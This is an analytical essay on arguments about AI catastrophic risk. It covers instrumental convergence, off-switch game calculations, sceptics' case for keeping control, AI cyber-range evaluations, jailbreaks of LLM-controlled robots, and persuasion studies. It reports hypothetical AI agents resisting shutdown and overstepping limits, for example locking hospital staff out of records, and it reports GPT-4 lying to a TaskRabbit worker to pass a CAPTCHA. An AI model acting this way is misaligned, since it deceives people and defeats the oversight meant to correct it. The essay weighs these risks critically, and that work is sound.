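Developers do not choose an agent's goal at random, as this counting assumes. Thorstad illustrates the problem with his own values. He rates helping an old lady across the street at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. If we reassign these numbers among the four acts in every possible way, a crime gets the highest number in three quarters of the cases. That does not mean he had a three in four chance of becoming a criminal, and adding more crimes to the list would raise the fraction without making him more dangerous.

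This seems to me the strongest objection to the theorems,

 and Tarsney says openly that he has not argued that real agents' goals would be anything close to random. The theorems may still describe what happens when training fails. Suppose that training gives 99 systems in 100 the intended goal, which includes letting people switch them off, and leaves the other with a random one. In the small case, three quarters of the failures would stay on, so 0.75 per cent of all systems would resist. That might be a tolerable fault rate for coffee machines. But companies run many copies of a single trained model, all with the same weights, so the figure is closer to a 0.75 per cent chance that every copy resists.

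Training could also make goals safer or more dangerous than goals chosen at random. Developers can directly reward a system for accepting correction, and the theorems don't show that this must fail. But developers also reward agents for finishing long tasks, which favours agents that get round obstacles over agents that give up. A person who can switch the agent off is one such obstacle, unless training teaches the agent to treat that person differently. Which influence is stronger depends on the training, and Gallow is right that nobody can work it out by reasoning alone.

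The coffee calculation used a goal that someone might really give a robot, rather than a random one, and left out one thing that the person also cared about. Thorstad's and Gallow's criticisms of random goals therefore don't affect it. To apply the calculation to a real system, we would need to know whether the system plans ahead for a result, whether its goal omits something important, and whether resisting would take little effort.

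### From useful to worth pursuing

In defining instrumental convergence, Bostrom starts from the claim that certain things would help an agent reach a wide range of goals, and infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Gallow points out that a billion dollars would help him with his goals, but he is not trying to become a billionaire, because it would take too much time and would probably fail. Thorstad would find money useful too, but says he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare.

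One reply is that a superintelligent system could get a billion dollars with hardly any effort. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the drawbacks would be small is already assuming something about the system's desires. That is true of drawbacks such as guilt, but it is less convincing for the time needed and the risk of failure, which matter to almost any agent trying to achieve something and which fall as its ability rises.

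In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin disputes the earlier claim that resources help at all. He argues that an action promotes a goal only in comparison with some other action. If the coffee robot buys a second coffee machine, it makes coffee more likely than if it stands still, but not more likely than if it walks to the machine already in the kitchen. On this view, the claim that acquiring extreme amounts of resources promotes almost any goal is incomplete unless it names the alternative. Sharadin concludes that arguments from instrumental convergence give us no reason to be scared.

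His point about comparison is sound, but his conclusion is too strong. An agent can always compare an action with the best of its other options. For the coffee robot, acquiring resources is worse than its best alternative, but for an agent with the goal of proving as many theorems as possible, acquiring more computers might well be better than the alternatives.

The fourth premise, that people can stand in the way, holds because people own the money and the computers and control the off switch. But one agent can have power without taking it from another. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so meek that each would accept anyone else's choice of toppings, so each has complete power over the pizza. Conflict arises when agents want different things and will not defer to each other.

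The published arguments are weakest on how far an agent would go in such a conflict. Thorstad notes that Turner's theorem is about avoiding being switched off. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents would go on to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. Even a system that did so might stop well short of disempowering humanity, just as most people want some money but very few want to rule the world.

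An agent could cause deaths on a smaller scale without that further step. For example, an agent might be told to move a hospital's records to a new system by morning. It might lock staff out of the records because it has to copy a record again each time they change it. A patient could then die because a doctor could not look up an allergy, even though the agent has no use for power once the move is finished.

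### A robot that is unsure what people want

The coffee robot disables its off switch because its goal is fixed regardless of what the person wants. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) proposes a different design, in which the robot's goal is to do what is best for a particular person, but it is uncertain what that is. It can act immediately without asking the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

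Suppose the robot puts a probability of 0.6 on the action being worth +10 to the person and 0.4 on its being worth −20. The person knows which it is. The three choices are worth:

- Acting at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- Switching itself off: 0
- Waiting for the person: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Waiting is best because the person stops the action in exactly the cases where it would do harm. The robot's own goal gives it a reason to leave its switch alone, without any added rule or penalty.

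This depends on the person making the right decision. If he makes the wrong one 20 per cent of the time, waiting is still the best choice, with an expected value of 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 20 = 3.2. If he is wrong more than about 43 per cent of the time, the robot should switch itself off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out the robot's choice for any pattern of beliefs and human irrationality, and calls the original paper's assumptions about both typically unrealistic.

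A confident robot is more worrying. If it puts a probability of 0.95 on the action being good, acting at once is worth 8.5. Waiting for a person who never errs is worth 9.5, but waiting for one who errs 20 per cent of the time is worth only 7.4, so the robot would bypass that person. That might be right if its confidence were justified, but a robot that was mistaken about what people want would make the same calculation. A robot would also normally become less uncertain as it learned, which would give it less reason to wait.

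The person must also know enough to judge the robot's actions. If he cannot tell good actions from bad ones, his best choice in the original example is to switch the robot off every time, so waiting is worth nothing. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies a version in which the players do not see everything. The confident robot also gains only 1 point by consulting even a perfect judge, so any delay that loses more than 1 point would remove the advantage of waiting.

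Above all, the robot must already have the goal of doing what is best for the person. A robot whose only goal is to deliver coffee would have no reason to wait for its owner, even if it were unsure what he wanted, because his wishes would not affect how well any of its choices served that goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a goal that would make a system leave its off switch alone, but developers would still have to find a way to train a system to have that goal and check that they had succeeded.

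## The case that AI is a tool people can control

Many sceptics about AI disasters think people can keep control of a machine even if nobody has perfected its goals, because people decide what it can access, what it may do and when to replace it. They therefore disagree with the starting point of the off-switch game, which is to make a robot safe by giving it the right kind of goal.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case for this position in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "a tool that we can and should remain in control of" and think this requires neither drastic laws nor technical breakthroughs. They call AI "normal" because they expect it to change the world over decades, as electricity and the internet did, which would give people time to correct mistakes. They still expect serious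 harm, mostly from people and companies using AI in ways that worsen problems such as inequality and surveillance. They leave out military AI, so their conclusions do not cover weapons that select their own targets.

Sceptics usually defend some combination of four claims: AI has no goals of its own, intelligence is not the same as power, people will have many chances to intervene, and talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI already does. Any of these claims could be true even if the others are false.

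### Goals that designers set

The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks that people who fear AI imagine it as an ambitious man. He wrote in a 2015 essay for the website Edge that their stories "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". In *Enlightenment Now* (2018) he says that they confuse intelligence with motivation. He argues that humans have both because natural selection, a competitive process, produced us, but that engineers could build a very intelligent machine that has no wish to dominate anyone.

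Pinker's argument is close to the orthogonality thesis, from which Bostrom draws the much gloomier conclusion that a highly intelligent machine may not care about people even if it doesn't want power. Pinker has a good answer to anyone who thinks intelligence itself produces ambition, but he has no answer to the example of the coffee robot, which has no ambition and disables its off switch only so that it can fetch the coffee.

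Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, is sceptical for nearly the opposite reason to Pinker. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2024 interview in which she called the claim that AI could destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative". She did not believe that a superintelligent system "wouldn't care about our values". If she means that any intelligent system would care about human values, her view rules out the paperclip maximizer, but it also contradicts Pinker's separation of intelligence from goals. Both could still be right that disaster is unlikely.

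Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks engineers write an AI's goals. In 2019, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador wrote in Scientific American that intelligence does not create a drive to dominate "any more than horns do". That year he also argued with Stuart Russell on Facebook about Russell's example of a robot that protects itself so that it can fetch coffee. LeCun said the robot would lose its reason to protect itself once the coffee arrived, and that people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards. He said that if the machine still misbehaved, they could add a term to its objective.

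Yann LeCun's 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* describes a machine that predicts the results of several possible series of actions, calculates a penalty for each, which the paper calls a "cost", and carries out the series with the lowest penalty. Training cannot change part of the penalty, so engineers could, for example, set that part very high for swinging a knife near a person.

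Today's language models get their goals from training instead, and training can instill the wrong goal without anyone noticing, as happened with the key collector. LeCun has said such models are not controllable, and he wants to replace them. His reassurance therefore applies to the systems he proposes, not to current ones. Even in those systems, the fixed cost functions would have to penalize every harmful way of reaching the goal.

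Much of the disagreement about goals is also about what the word means. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, find no strong evidence that language models have genuine intentions. But they also define an "agentic tool" as a system that pursues specified goals with some autonomy while people set its objectives and limits. The argument about harmful actions depends only on systems pursuing goals in this second sense.

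### Intelligence is not power

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor divide the feared disaster into two steps: growing capability gives a system power, and that power leads to a loss of human control. People who fear superintelligence tend to think nobody can prevent the first step, so they try to make sure a powerful system will be benevolent. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capability will probably keep increasing, but they want to prevent it from turning into power, so they do not need to settle what goals a machine would have.

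"AI as Normal Technology" defines power as the ability to change one's environment, which people get mostly from tools and knowledge that take time to build. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, surpassed every human within hours because losing a game does no harm. Self-driving cars also improved through practice and correction, but over more than two decades, because mistakes on the road can kill. Electricity hardly affected productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, until factory owners redesigned their buildings around it. Steven Pinker likewise writes in *Enlightenment Now* that people gain knowledge by testing explanations against reality, "not by running an algorithm faster and faster".

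Narayanan and Kapoor also think that many tasks leave little room for a machine to outdo people. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The mathematics of forecasting shows what they have in mind. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If the true chance is *p* and the forecast is *f*, the average score is

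(*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

Suppose a candidate has a 70 per cent chance of winning. A forecaster who says 80 per cent will have an average squared error of 0.01 + 0.21 = 0.22, and a perfect forecaster will average 0.21. The best possible machine could improve on the first forecaster by only 0.01, because the rest of the error comes from chance.

However, better information can reduce that remaining error. If a system found evidence that put the candidate's chance at 90 per cent, the unavoidable part would fall to 0.09. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted this in a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, and replied that people can use new data and AI tools too. That is a good reply to the question of whether people will still have useful work, but a weaker one to whether a system could outwit the people in charge of it, because they might be relying on the system they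 need to check.

Slow institutions also protect us better against large disasters than small ones. Automating a whole economy might take decades, but a single hospital can give an agent access to its records much sooner. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a finding that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, though for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Those figures are two years old, and an average across the economy would not reveal the few places where AI had been given dangerous access.

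Narayanan has since qualified the claim. The 2025 guide said that the framework would hold even if AI began to improve its own design (recursive self-improvement), because many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the system. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) defends the framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, and gives recursive self-improvement as an example. He still denies that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, an interview from the same year, he includes existential threats among the "valid things to worry about", but expects AI's effects to take decades.

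### Many chances to intervene

The case rests partly on controls that engineers already use. One is the principle of least privilege, which gives each program only the access its task requires. Under this principle, the agent that locks hospital staff out of patients' records while it copies them could copy the records but not lock them. If its task required locking some records, a circuit breaker could stop it once it had locked more than a few, and a log of reversible changes would let staff undo the damage. None of these controls requires anyone to know the agent's goal. Narayanan and Kapoor say in AI as Normal Technology that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

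Several safeguards together can be much stronger than one. If each of three safeguards misses one dangerous action in ten, and their failures are unrelated, all three will miss only one in a thousand. But if every action that gets past the first safeguard also gets past the others, the three together still miss one in ten. With ordinary faults, the safeguards' failures are usually close to unrelated, but an agent that searches for a way around its restrictions may find actions that get past all three. This is the main reason to doubt that methods that work on ordinary software will work equally well on capable agents.

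Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no organisation would give power to a system like the one in the paperclip story. A robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible might run red lights or steal the paperclips. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with a factory.

Their own examples cast some doubt on this. The health-software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had seemed accurate in the company's tests, but one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, and in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. Narayanan and Kapoor use this example to explain why cautious organisations adopt complex models slowly, but hospitals had adopted this one before learning that it did not work. They also say that safety failures contributed to the end of Uber's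 self-driving unit. That correction came after Elaine Herzberg's death, and people can learn from accidents in this way only if the first one is survivable.

Passing the early tests would also prove little if a system behaved well only because it could not yet get away with behaving badly. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that AI models have shown some deception in tests but call it "a mere engineering problem". Developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to look for signs of deception, which nobody could do to a human conspirator. But calling deception an engineering problem does not show that these methods work well enough to solve it.

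Swoboda and colleagues restate a popular version of this case as the checkpoints argument. Its premises are that a dangerous superintelligence could arise only if people passed several checkpoints, and that they would have a chance to intervene at each one. They would have to build the system, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the economy, let it have access to weapons and fail to switch it off. The conclusion is that people can prevent the disaster. In Pinker's version, "The way to deal with this threat is straightforward: don't build one." Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, asked in 2016, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?"

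Swoboda and colleagues reject the checkpoints that come after a superintelligence exists, arguing that such a system could earn money by trading, hack its way to weapons and copy itself before anyone switched it off. They base this largely on defining a superintelligence as something that greatly exceeds people in virtually every field. This is a fair reply to someone who accepts that such a system could exist, but it assumes what Narayanan and Kapoor deny, which is that capability turns into power so easily.

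Their objection to the earliest checkpoint is stronger. People would have to recognise that they were about to build something dangerous, and competitors would have to agree to stop. When the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the risks of advanced AI and employs one of the paper's authors, called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading AI company joined. Companies might behave differently after a disaster. But the argument's conclusion is only that people could stop, and many of those who are worried accept that but doubt that people will.

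Schmidt has at least partly changed his mind. By 2023 he was calling AI an existential risk, although Swoboda and colleagues note that he was more worried about malicious use than superintelligence. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, used to think machines smarter than people were at least 30 years away. He left Google in 2023 so he could warn about them freely.

A related argument, which Swoboda and colleagues call the argument from human frailty, is that AI threatens humanity only in combination with human failings such as carelessness and malice. Proponents conclude that there is little need to study AI takeovers, because we already have good reasons to reduce those failings. Swoboda and colleagues answer that the first premise is either doubtful or trivial. If "frailty" covers every mistake anyone could make in building a machine, then all technological harm comes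 from frailty, and knowing this doesn't help us prevent any of it. They also find that the conclusion doesn't follow, since we may need to study AI takeovers to find out which failings matter. Their reply seems right to me.

A sceptical 2016 article in The Conversation gives the example of an AI system that controls America's nuclear missiles and mistakes a reactor meltdown for a Soviet attack. The president tells it to stand down, but his voice is shaking, so the system infers that someone is coercing him and fires. The article blames human incompetence, not an evil machine. That is a reasonable way to assign blame, but the system in the example still pursues its assigned goal and overrides the person trying to stop it.

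Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could find out. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the question. The comparison supports doing the research, but not relaxing in the meantime. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from forecasters at the AI Futures Project who expect much faster change, disputes both the category of "speculative" risk and the claim that control without alignment is enough.

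### Whether extinction is a distraction

The last of the four claims is about priorities, and its truth doesn't depend on how likely AI is to kill everyone. Mitchell told her interviewer that the focus on existential threats takes attention away from "things that are really important right now". Other critics say it distracts from biased decisions, misinformation and the loss of privacy.

Swoboda and colleagues examine the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harm. They state it in two premises. The first is that such talk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the debate, and turns public discussion and politicians' proposals towards future risks. The second is that if it has these effects, it distracts from present harm. The argument is valid, but they find little evidence for either premise. They think ChatGPT explains the rise in investment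 better than talk of extinction does. They also point out that in 2024 California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

They are right that the critics have not proved their case, but their evidence does not refute it. For example, they cite continued funding for organisations that work on AI ethics, but that funding might have grown faster if nobody had talked about extinction. They also concede that some distraction is possible, because measures against one kind of risk may do nothing about another.

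Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings of an AI catastrophe distract people from AI's present harms in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read headlines about its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Every group was more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe.

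This is good evidence against the idea that readers have a fixed amount of worry. It doesn't address competition for money and time, which really are limited. A foundation that gives a million dollars to research on extinction cannot spend the same million on the problem of biased hiring software, and a parliament has a limited number of days for debate. The experiments also measured reactions to only a few headlines, which may differ from the effects of years of news coverage.

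### The premises that divide the two sides

In *Why They Disagree* (December 2025, revised September 2026), Koçak, Puranam and Truong looked for the source of the disagreement in Lex Fridman's podcast interviews with AI researchers and executives. They used several language models to break each guest's argument into premises and sort the premises by type. The guests reached 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 87 were optimistic and 106 were pessimistic. They also used the models to compare optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones and mark the "root" disagreements, those that did not depend on another disagreement.

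| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| How one thing causes another | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| What will happen | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| What is or was the case | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| What is good or bad | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The remaining disagreements are about definitions. The two sides mostly agree about present facts and what would be bad, but disagree about how AI will behave and how fast it will develop. In the models' comparison of LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control superintelligence permanently, the two have three root disagreements: whether capability will grow gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether people could recover from a serious failure, and whether the long history of countermeasures to new technologies applies to failures people could not recover from.

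Podcast guests are not a random sample of experts, and language models made every classification. Two human reviewers accepted nearly all the arguments the models extracted from a sample of interviews, but they did not check how the models classified the disagreements. Still, the result fits the arguments above. Pinker and Bostrom agree that goals are separate from intelligence, and Narayanan and Kapoor agree with their opponents that capability will keep rising. The two sides disagree mostly about cause and effect, which evidence can in principle settle.

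### What the sceptics' claims predict

- If AI has only the goals that designers set, agents that meet an obstacle should stop or ask for help unless someone has told them to get round it. Agents that repeatedly evaded restrictions nobody had told them to evade would count against the claim, whether or not they wanted anything.
- If intelligence is not power, large improvements in AI models should take many years to change the world outside the laboratory. Asked what 2027 would look like, Narayanan and Kapoor answered in AI as Normal Technology that it would be much like 2025. Trained people should also keep pace with AI at forecasting and at persuading others to act against their own interests. Experiments in which AI persuades people to give to charity are a weak test of this, because people often do so willingly.
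- If people have enough chances to intervene, they should discover dangerous behaviour in tests and minor uses before it appears where it can kill, and limits on access should hold even against an agent that looks for gaps in them.
- If talk of extinction distracts from present harm, then money, staff or legislative time for present harms should fall, or grow more slowly, where such talk increases than in similar places where it does not.

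## Whether a program without a body can act on the physical world

Software can kill when engineers connect it to a dangerous machine, as happened with the Therac-25 and the 737 MAX. Sceptics are usually thinking instead of a program that runs in a data centre and exchanges text with its users. To hurt anybody, that program would have to break into someone else's machine over a network, operate a robot or laboratory that someone had connected to it, or get a person to act for it.

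### Machinery reached through networks

People were using code to break machinery long before language models existed. Stuxnet, a program that security researchers discovered in 2010 and that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, attacked a uranium-enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran. It targeted the plant's programmable logic controllers, industrial computers that read sensors and automate equipment such as circuit breakers and gas valves. Stuxnet changed the speed of the centrifuges while the operators' screens showed normal readings. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, estimated that it may have wrecked about 1,000 of them. Nobody reported a death. The plant's control network was not on the internet, so somebody probably carried the program in on a USB drive, perhaps without knowing it.

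In December 2015, intruders took over operators' computers at three Ukrainian electricity companies and opened circuit breakers, cutting power to about 225,000 customers for up to six hours. A year later, part of Kyiv lost power for about an hour after a malicious program automatically sent commands to a substation's equipment. Both times, staff restored power by operating the equipment manually, and there were no reported deaths.

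The attack that came closest to removing a safeguard hit a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017. The intruders reached the separate system that shuts the plant down when conditions become dangerous. Their program triggered a shutdown, apparently by accident, and nobody was hurt. A safety system that intruders can reprogram over a network protects much less than hardware circuits like the Therac-20's.

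Such attacks became more frequent in 2026. The FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) warned that attackers had locked water companies in at least seven US states out of their controllers, causing flooding and a loss of pressure that can let untreated groundwater seep into pipes. Officials had no evidence that the drinking water had become unsafe, according to Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *Hackers Target Water Systems in at Least Seven States*. In July an attack shut down a small British power plant for four days, with no noticeable effect on the national supply, as Help Net Security's *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (2026) reports.

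In October hackers heated refrigerators in hundreds of French supermarkets, some of them to 50°C. Khaleej Times' *French supermarkets suffer refrigerator shutdown after 'unprecedented' cyberattack* (2026) reports that Paris prosecutors said the attack also started fires. However, Eastern Eye's *French supermarkets hit by cyberattack that overheated fridges and destroyed food* reports that one of the largest affected groups had heard of smoke but no fires in its shops.

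An attack on computers can also contribute to a death without interfering with any machinery. On 3 June 2024 criminals used ransomware, a program that locks a victim's data until the victim pays, to attack Synnovis, which runs laboratories for hospitals in south-east London. The attack disrupted more than 10,000 appointments. According to the BBC's *Ransomware attack contributed to patient's death* (2025), King's College Hospital's trust later said several factors had led to one patient's death, including "a long wait for a blood test result" due to the attack.

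The trust did not say that the patient would have lived if the result had arrived on time, so we don't know whether the attack passes the but-for test. The same question arose in Germany in 2020, when a woman died after ransomware at a Düsseldorf hospital forced her ambulance to drive to another city. Prosecutors at first treated the attack as a possible cause of her death, but concluded that she was so ill that she would probably have died anyway.

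### Whether an AI model can carry out the attack

People planned all these attacks, and nobody has shown that an AI model carried any of them out. To test whether a model could, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated networks, called ranges, and tells models to break into them. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours.

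AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, in three of its ten attempts. The following month, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model had also completed Cooling Tower, a range that includes industrial control systems. The earlier version had failed to complete that range. In December two OpenAI models completed Zero Energy, a harder range where AISI had not built in any route for an attacker.

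| Range | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (April) | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version (May) | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version (May) | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra (December) | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra (December) | 12 of 12 |

The improvement from three successes to six could easily be luck, because a difference at least that large would occur more than a third of the time if the two versions were equally good. The Zero Energy results are much more consistent, and an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every attempt at that range.

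A small improvement in a model's reliability at each step can also greatly increase its chance of completing a long attack. If all 32 steps were equally difficult and a single failure ended the attempt, a model would need to succeed at 96.3 per cent of steps to finish three times in ten, and at 98.4 per cent to finish six times in ten. This calculation is simplified, because real steps differ in difficulty and models can often recover from mistakes.

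The ranges leave out much of what protects a real company. In The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, the model started with access to the network, which nobody was defending, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. Zero Energy had automated defences but no security staff to respond. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and had to turn off one of Windows' protections. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* adds that a setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, but did not give them any passwords.

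Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the results do not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. It also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. An attacker who can choose a target doesn't need to be able to break into every organisation. The water companies were hit because their controllers were exposed to the internet, and the attacks required no great skill.

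An attacker who breaks into an office network must still gain control of the machinery to move it. The consulting firm Booz Allen tested whether AI models could do this, using real industrial equipment in its own laboratory, set up to resemble a factory. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) reports that the models met all eight of the firm's objectives, and in the last test they took control of a robotic arm and moved it. In one run, a model took just over 16 minutes to get from the edge of the network to the part that controls machinery. The test's rules, rather than any limit on the models' abilities, made them wait for a person's approval before any physical action. Booz Allen sells cybersecurity services and chose the objectives itself, so an independent repetition would be stronger evidence.

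Outside the laboratory, the evidence is weaker. Attackers used Claude and other commercial AI against several Mexican government bodies, and the AI identified a system at a water utility as a possible way to reach the utility's machinery. The security company Dragos found no evidence that the attackers reached the machinery. Another security company, Frenos, found that leading models produced workable plans for attacking infrastructure in about 90 per cent of attempts. But Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* notes that some of the plans left out critical steps or assumed access the attacker did not have, and that Frenos did not show that a model could choose a target and attack it without human direction.

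### Robots and laboratories

An AI model can control a machine without breaking into it if the machine's owner has connected the two. Driverless taxis are the most familiar robots that depend on trained models. More general robots are less reliable. In 2025 Google DeepMind demonstrated robots that could fold paper and pack a snack into a bag when asked in ordinary language. But in October that year, Andon Labs had language models direct a robot vacuum cleaner on errands around an office, and the best model completed 40 per cent of the tasks on average, compared with 95 per cent for people. Those models are now a year old, so newer ones may do better.

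A program can act on the physical world through laboratory equipment, much of which already takes instructions from a computer. In 2023 Boiko and colleagues described Coscientist, a system based on GPT-4 that looked up how to carry out two well-known chemical reactions, wrote the instructions for a liquid-handling robot and produced the intended compounds. In their tests people still moved some sample plates by hand but made none of the decisions. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had reduced the cost of making a protein by 40 per cent after designing more than 36,000 reactions for an automated laboratory, where staff prepared and loaded the chemicals.

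Novices using AI struggled with practical work in the biology trial, but they could do better with such laboratories, because a user who can send instructions to a robot needs less manual skill. A laboratory's owners can still refuse an order, so the danger would depend on how well they check their customers and the experiments they are asked to run.

*Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (Robey et al., 2024) tested whether safeguards in a language model still work when the model controls a robot, using a simulated self-driving system, a wheeled robot and a commercial robot dog. The models generally refused direct requests to do something harmful, such as hitting a pedestrian or carrying a bomb to a target. When a program automatically reworded the requests, all three systems complied with every harmful task in the study.

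That is strong evidence that the safeguards of the time were poor. But the models were from 2024 or earlier, a person was deliberately trying to defeat the safeguards, and nobody was in danger during the tests. The study measured whether a robot would accept a harmful instruction, not whether it could carry one out against people trying to stop it.

### People as the channel

Software can also act through people by paying, asking or deceiving them. An agent with an email account and a way to send money can advertise a job, give instructions and pay whoever does it. The worker may never learn that the employer is a program, or what the job is for.

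The best-known case comes from tests of GPT-4 before its release in 2023. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, was checking whether the model could acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The model needed to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out programs, and it asked a worker on the odd-job website TaskRabbit to solve it. The worker asked whether it was a robot. The model replied that it was not, and that it had a vision impairment that made the images hard to see, and the worker then helped.

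The researchers suggested TaskRabbit to GPT-4 and operated the web browser for it, although people often tell this story as if the model had thought of everything itself. GPT-4 did come up with the lie itself, and it worked. In 2025 an Anthropic model running a small office shop could email workers itself, asking staff at Andon Labs to restock the shelves for an hourly fee. Those workers knew that their customer was an AI.

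A program can act through people only if they believe it or at least go along with it. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) measured how far conversations with 19 language models moved the political opinions of nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a scale from 0 to 100. The most persuasive setup shifted ratings by about 16 points on average, and by about 26 points among those who initially disagreed. Around 30 per cent of the factual claims it made were inaccurate.

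A later preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026), found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

The donation result is the more relevant of the two because people gave something up instead of just moving a slider. But it is weak evidence on whether an AI could persuade anyone to hurt a stranger, which no ethical experiment could test directly. The case of Jonathan Gavalas, who allegedly drove to a storage centre with knives because of what Gemini told him, suggests that a few vulnerable people might attempt it.

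A program may not need to be very persuasive if it can approach enough people. Suppose one person in 1,000 would agree to a suspicious job. A program that contacted 5,000 people would have a 99.3 per cent chance of finding at least one who agreed, since the chance that all 5,000 refuse is 0.999^5,000, or about 0.7 per cent. But if one person in 100 reported the offer to the police or the website, there would be about 50 reports. A program trying to stay unnoticed would do better to offer a job that looked harmless.

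In 2017 two women smeared a nerve agent on the face of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at Kuala Lumpur airport, and he died. Both said that men had hired them to play pranks for a television show. Malaysian prosecutors dropped the murder charge against one of them and accepted a guilty plea to a lesser charge from the other. If the women were telling the truth, the men used them to kill someone even though they weren't willing to hurt anybody. But the men met the women, rehearsed the prank with them and supplied the poison, and a program without a body would have needed other helpers to do that.

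### Whether people have to hand over control

Guillaume Thierry, a cognitive neuroscientist at Bangor University, thinks AI could in theory kill large numbers of people, but says this "depends in large part on humans deciding to give it executive control". He was relaxed about AI while it only gave advice. On this view, people can avoid the danger by using AI only as an adviser.

This is right about machines with no network connection and a person at the controls. It is also right that AISI's models had access to the ranges because people gave it to them. But in the attacks on Ukraine's grid and the American water companies, nobody gave the attackers control. The companies had given it to ordinary controllers, and the attackers took it from those controllers. An AI model that can break into such a system could do the same, and in 2026 agents broke into computers without anyone asking them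 to.

Software already controls a great deal of physical equipment. CBS News' *Iran-linked hackers blamed for taking down U.K. power plant for first time* gives estimates of between 12 million and more than 70 million programmable logic controllers (PLCs) in use. They control temperature and pressure in chemical plants, the speed of trains and lifts, and backup power in hospitals. Some insulin pumps adjust a patient's dose automatically. Most of these devices run ordinary programs, but operators are beginning to add AI. ExecutiveGov's *US, Allies Release Guidance on Securing AI-Integrated OT* describes official advice from several countries on the use of AI, including language models and agents, in industrial systems. The advice recommends that human operators keep oversight. Oversight protects people only if the operators have time to examine what they approve, and some Israeli officers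 who used the AI targeting system Lavender said they did not have that time.

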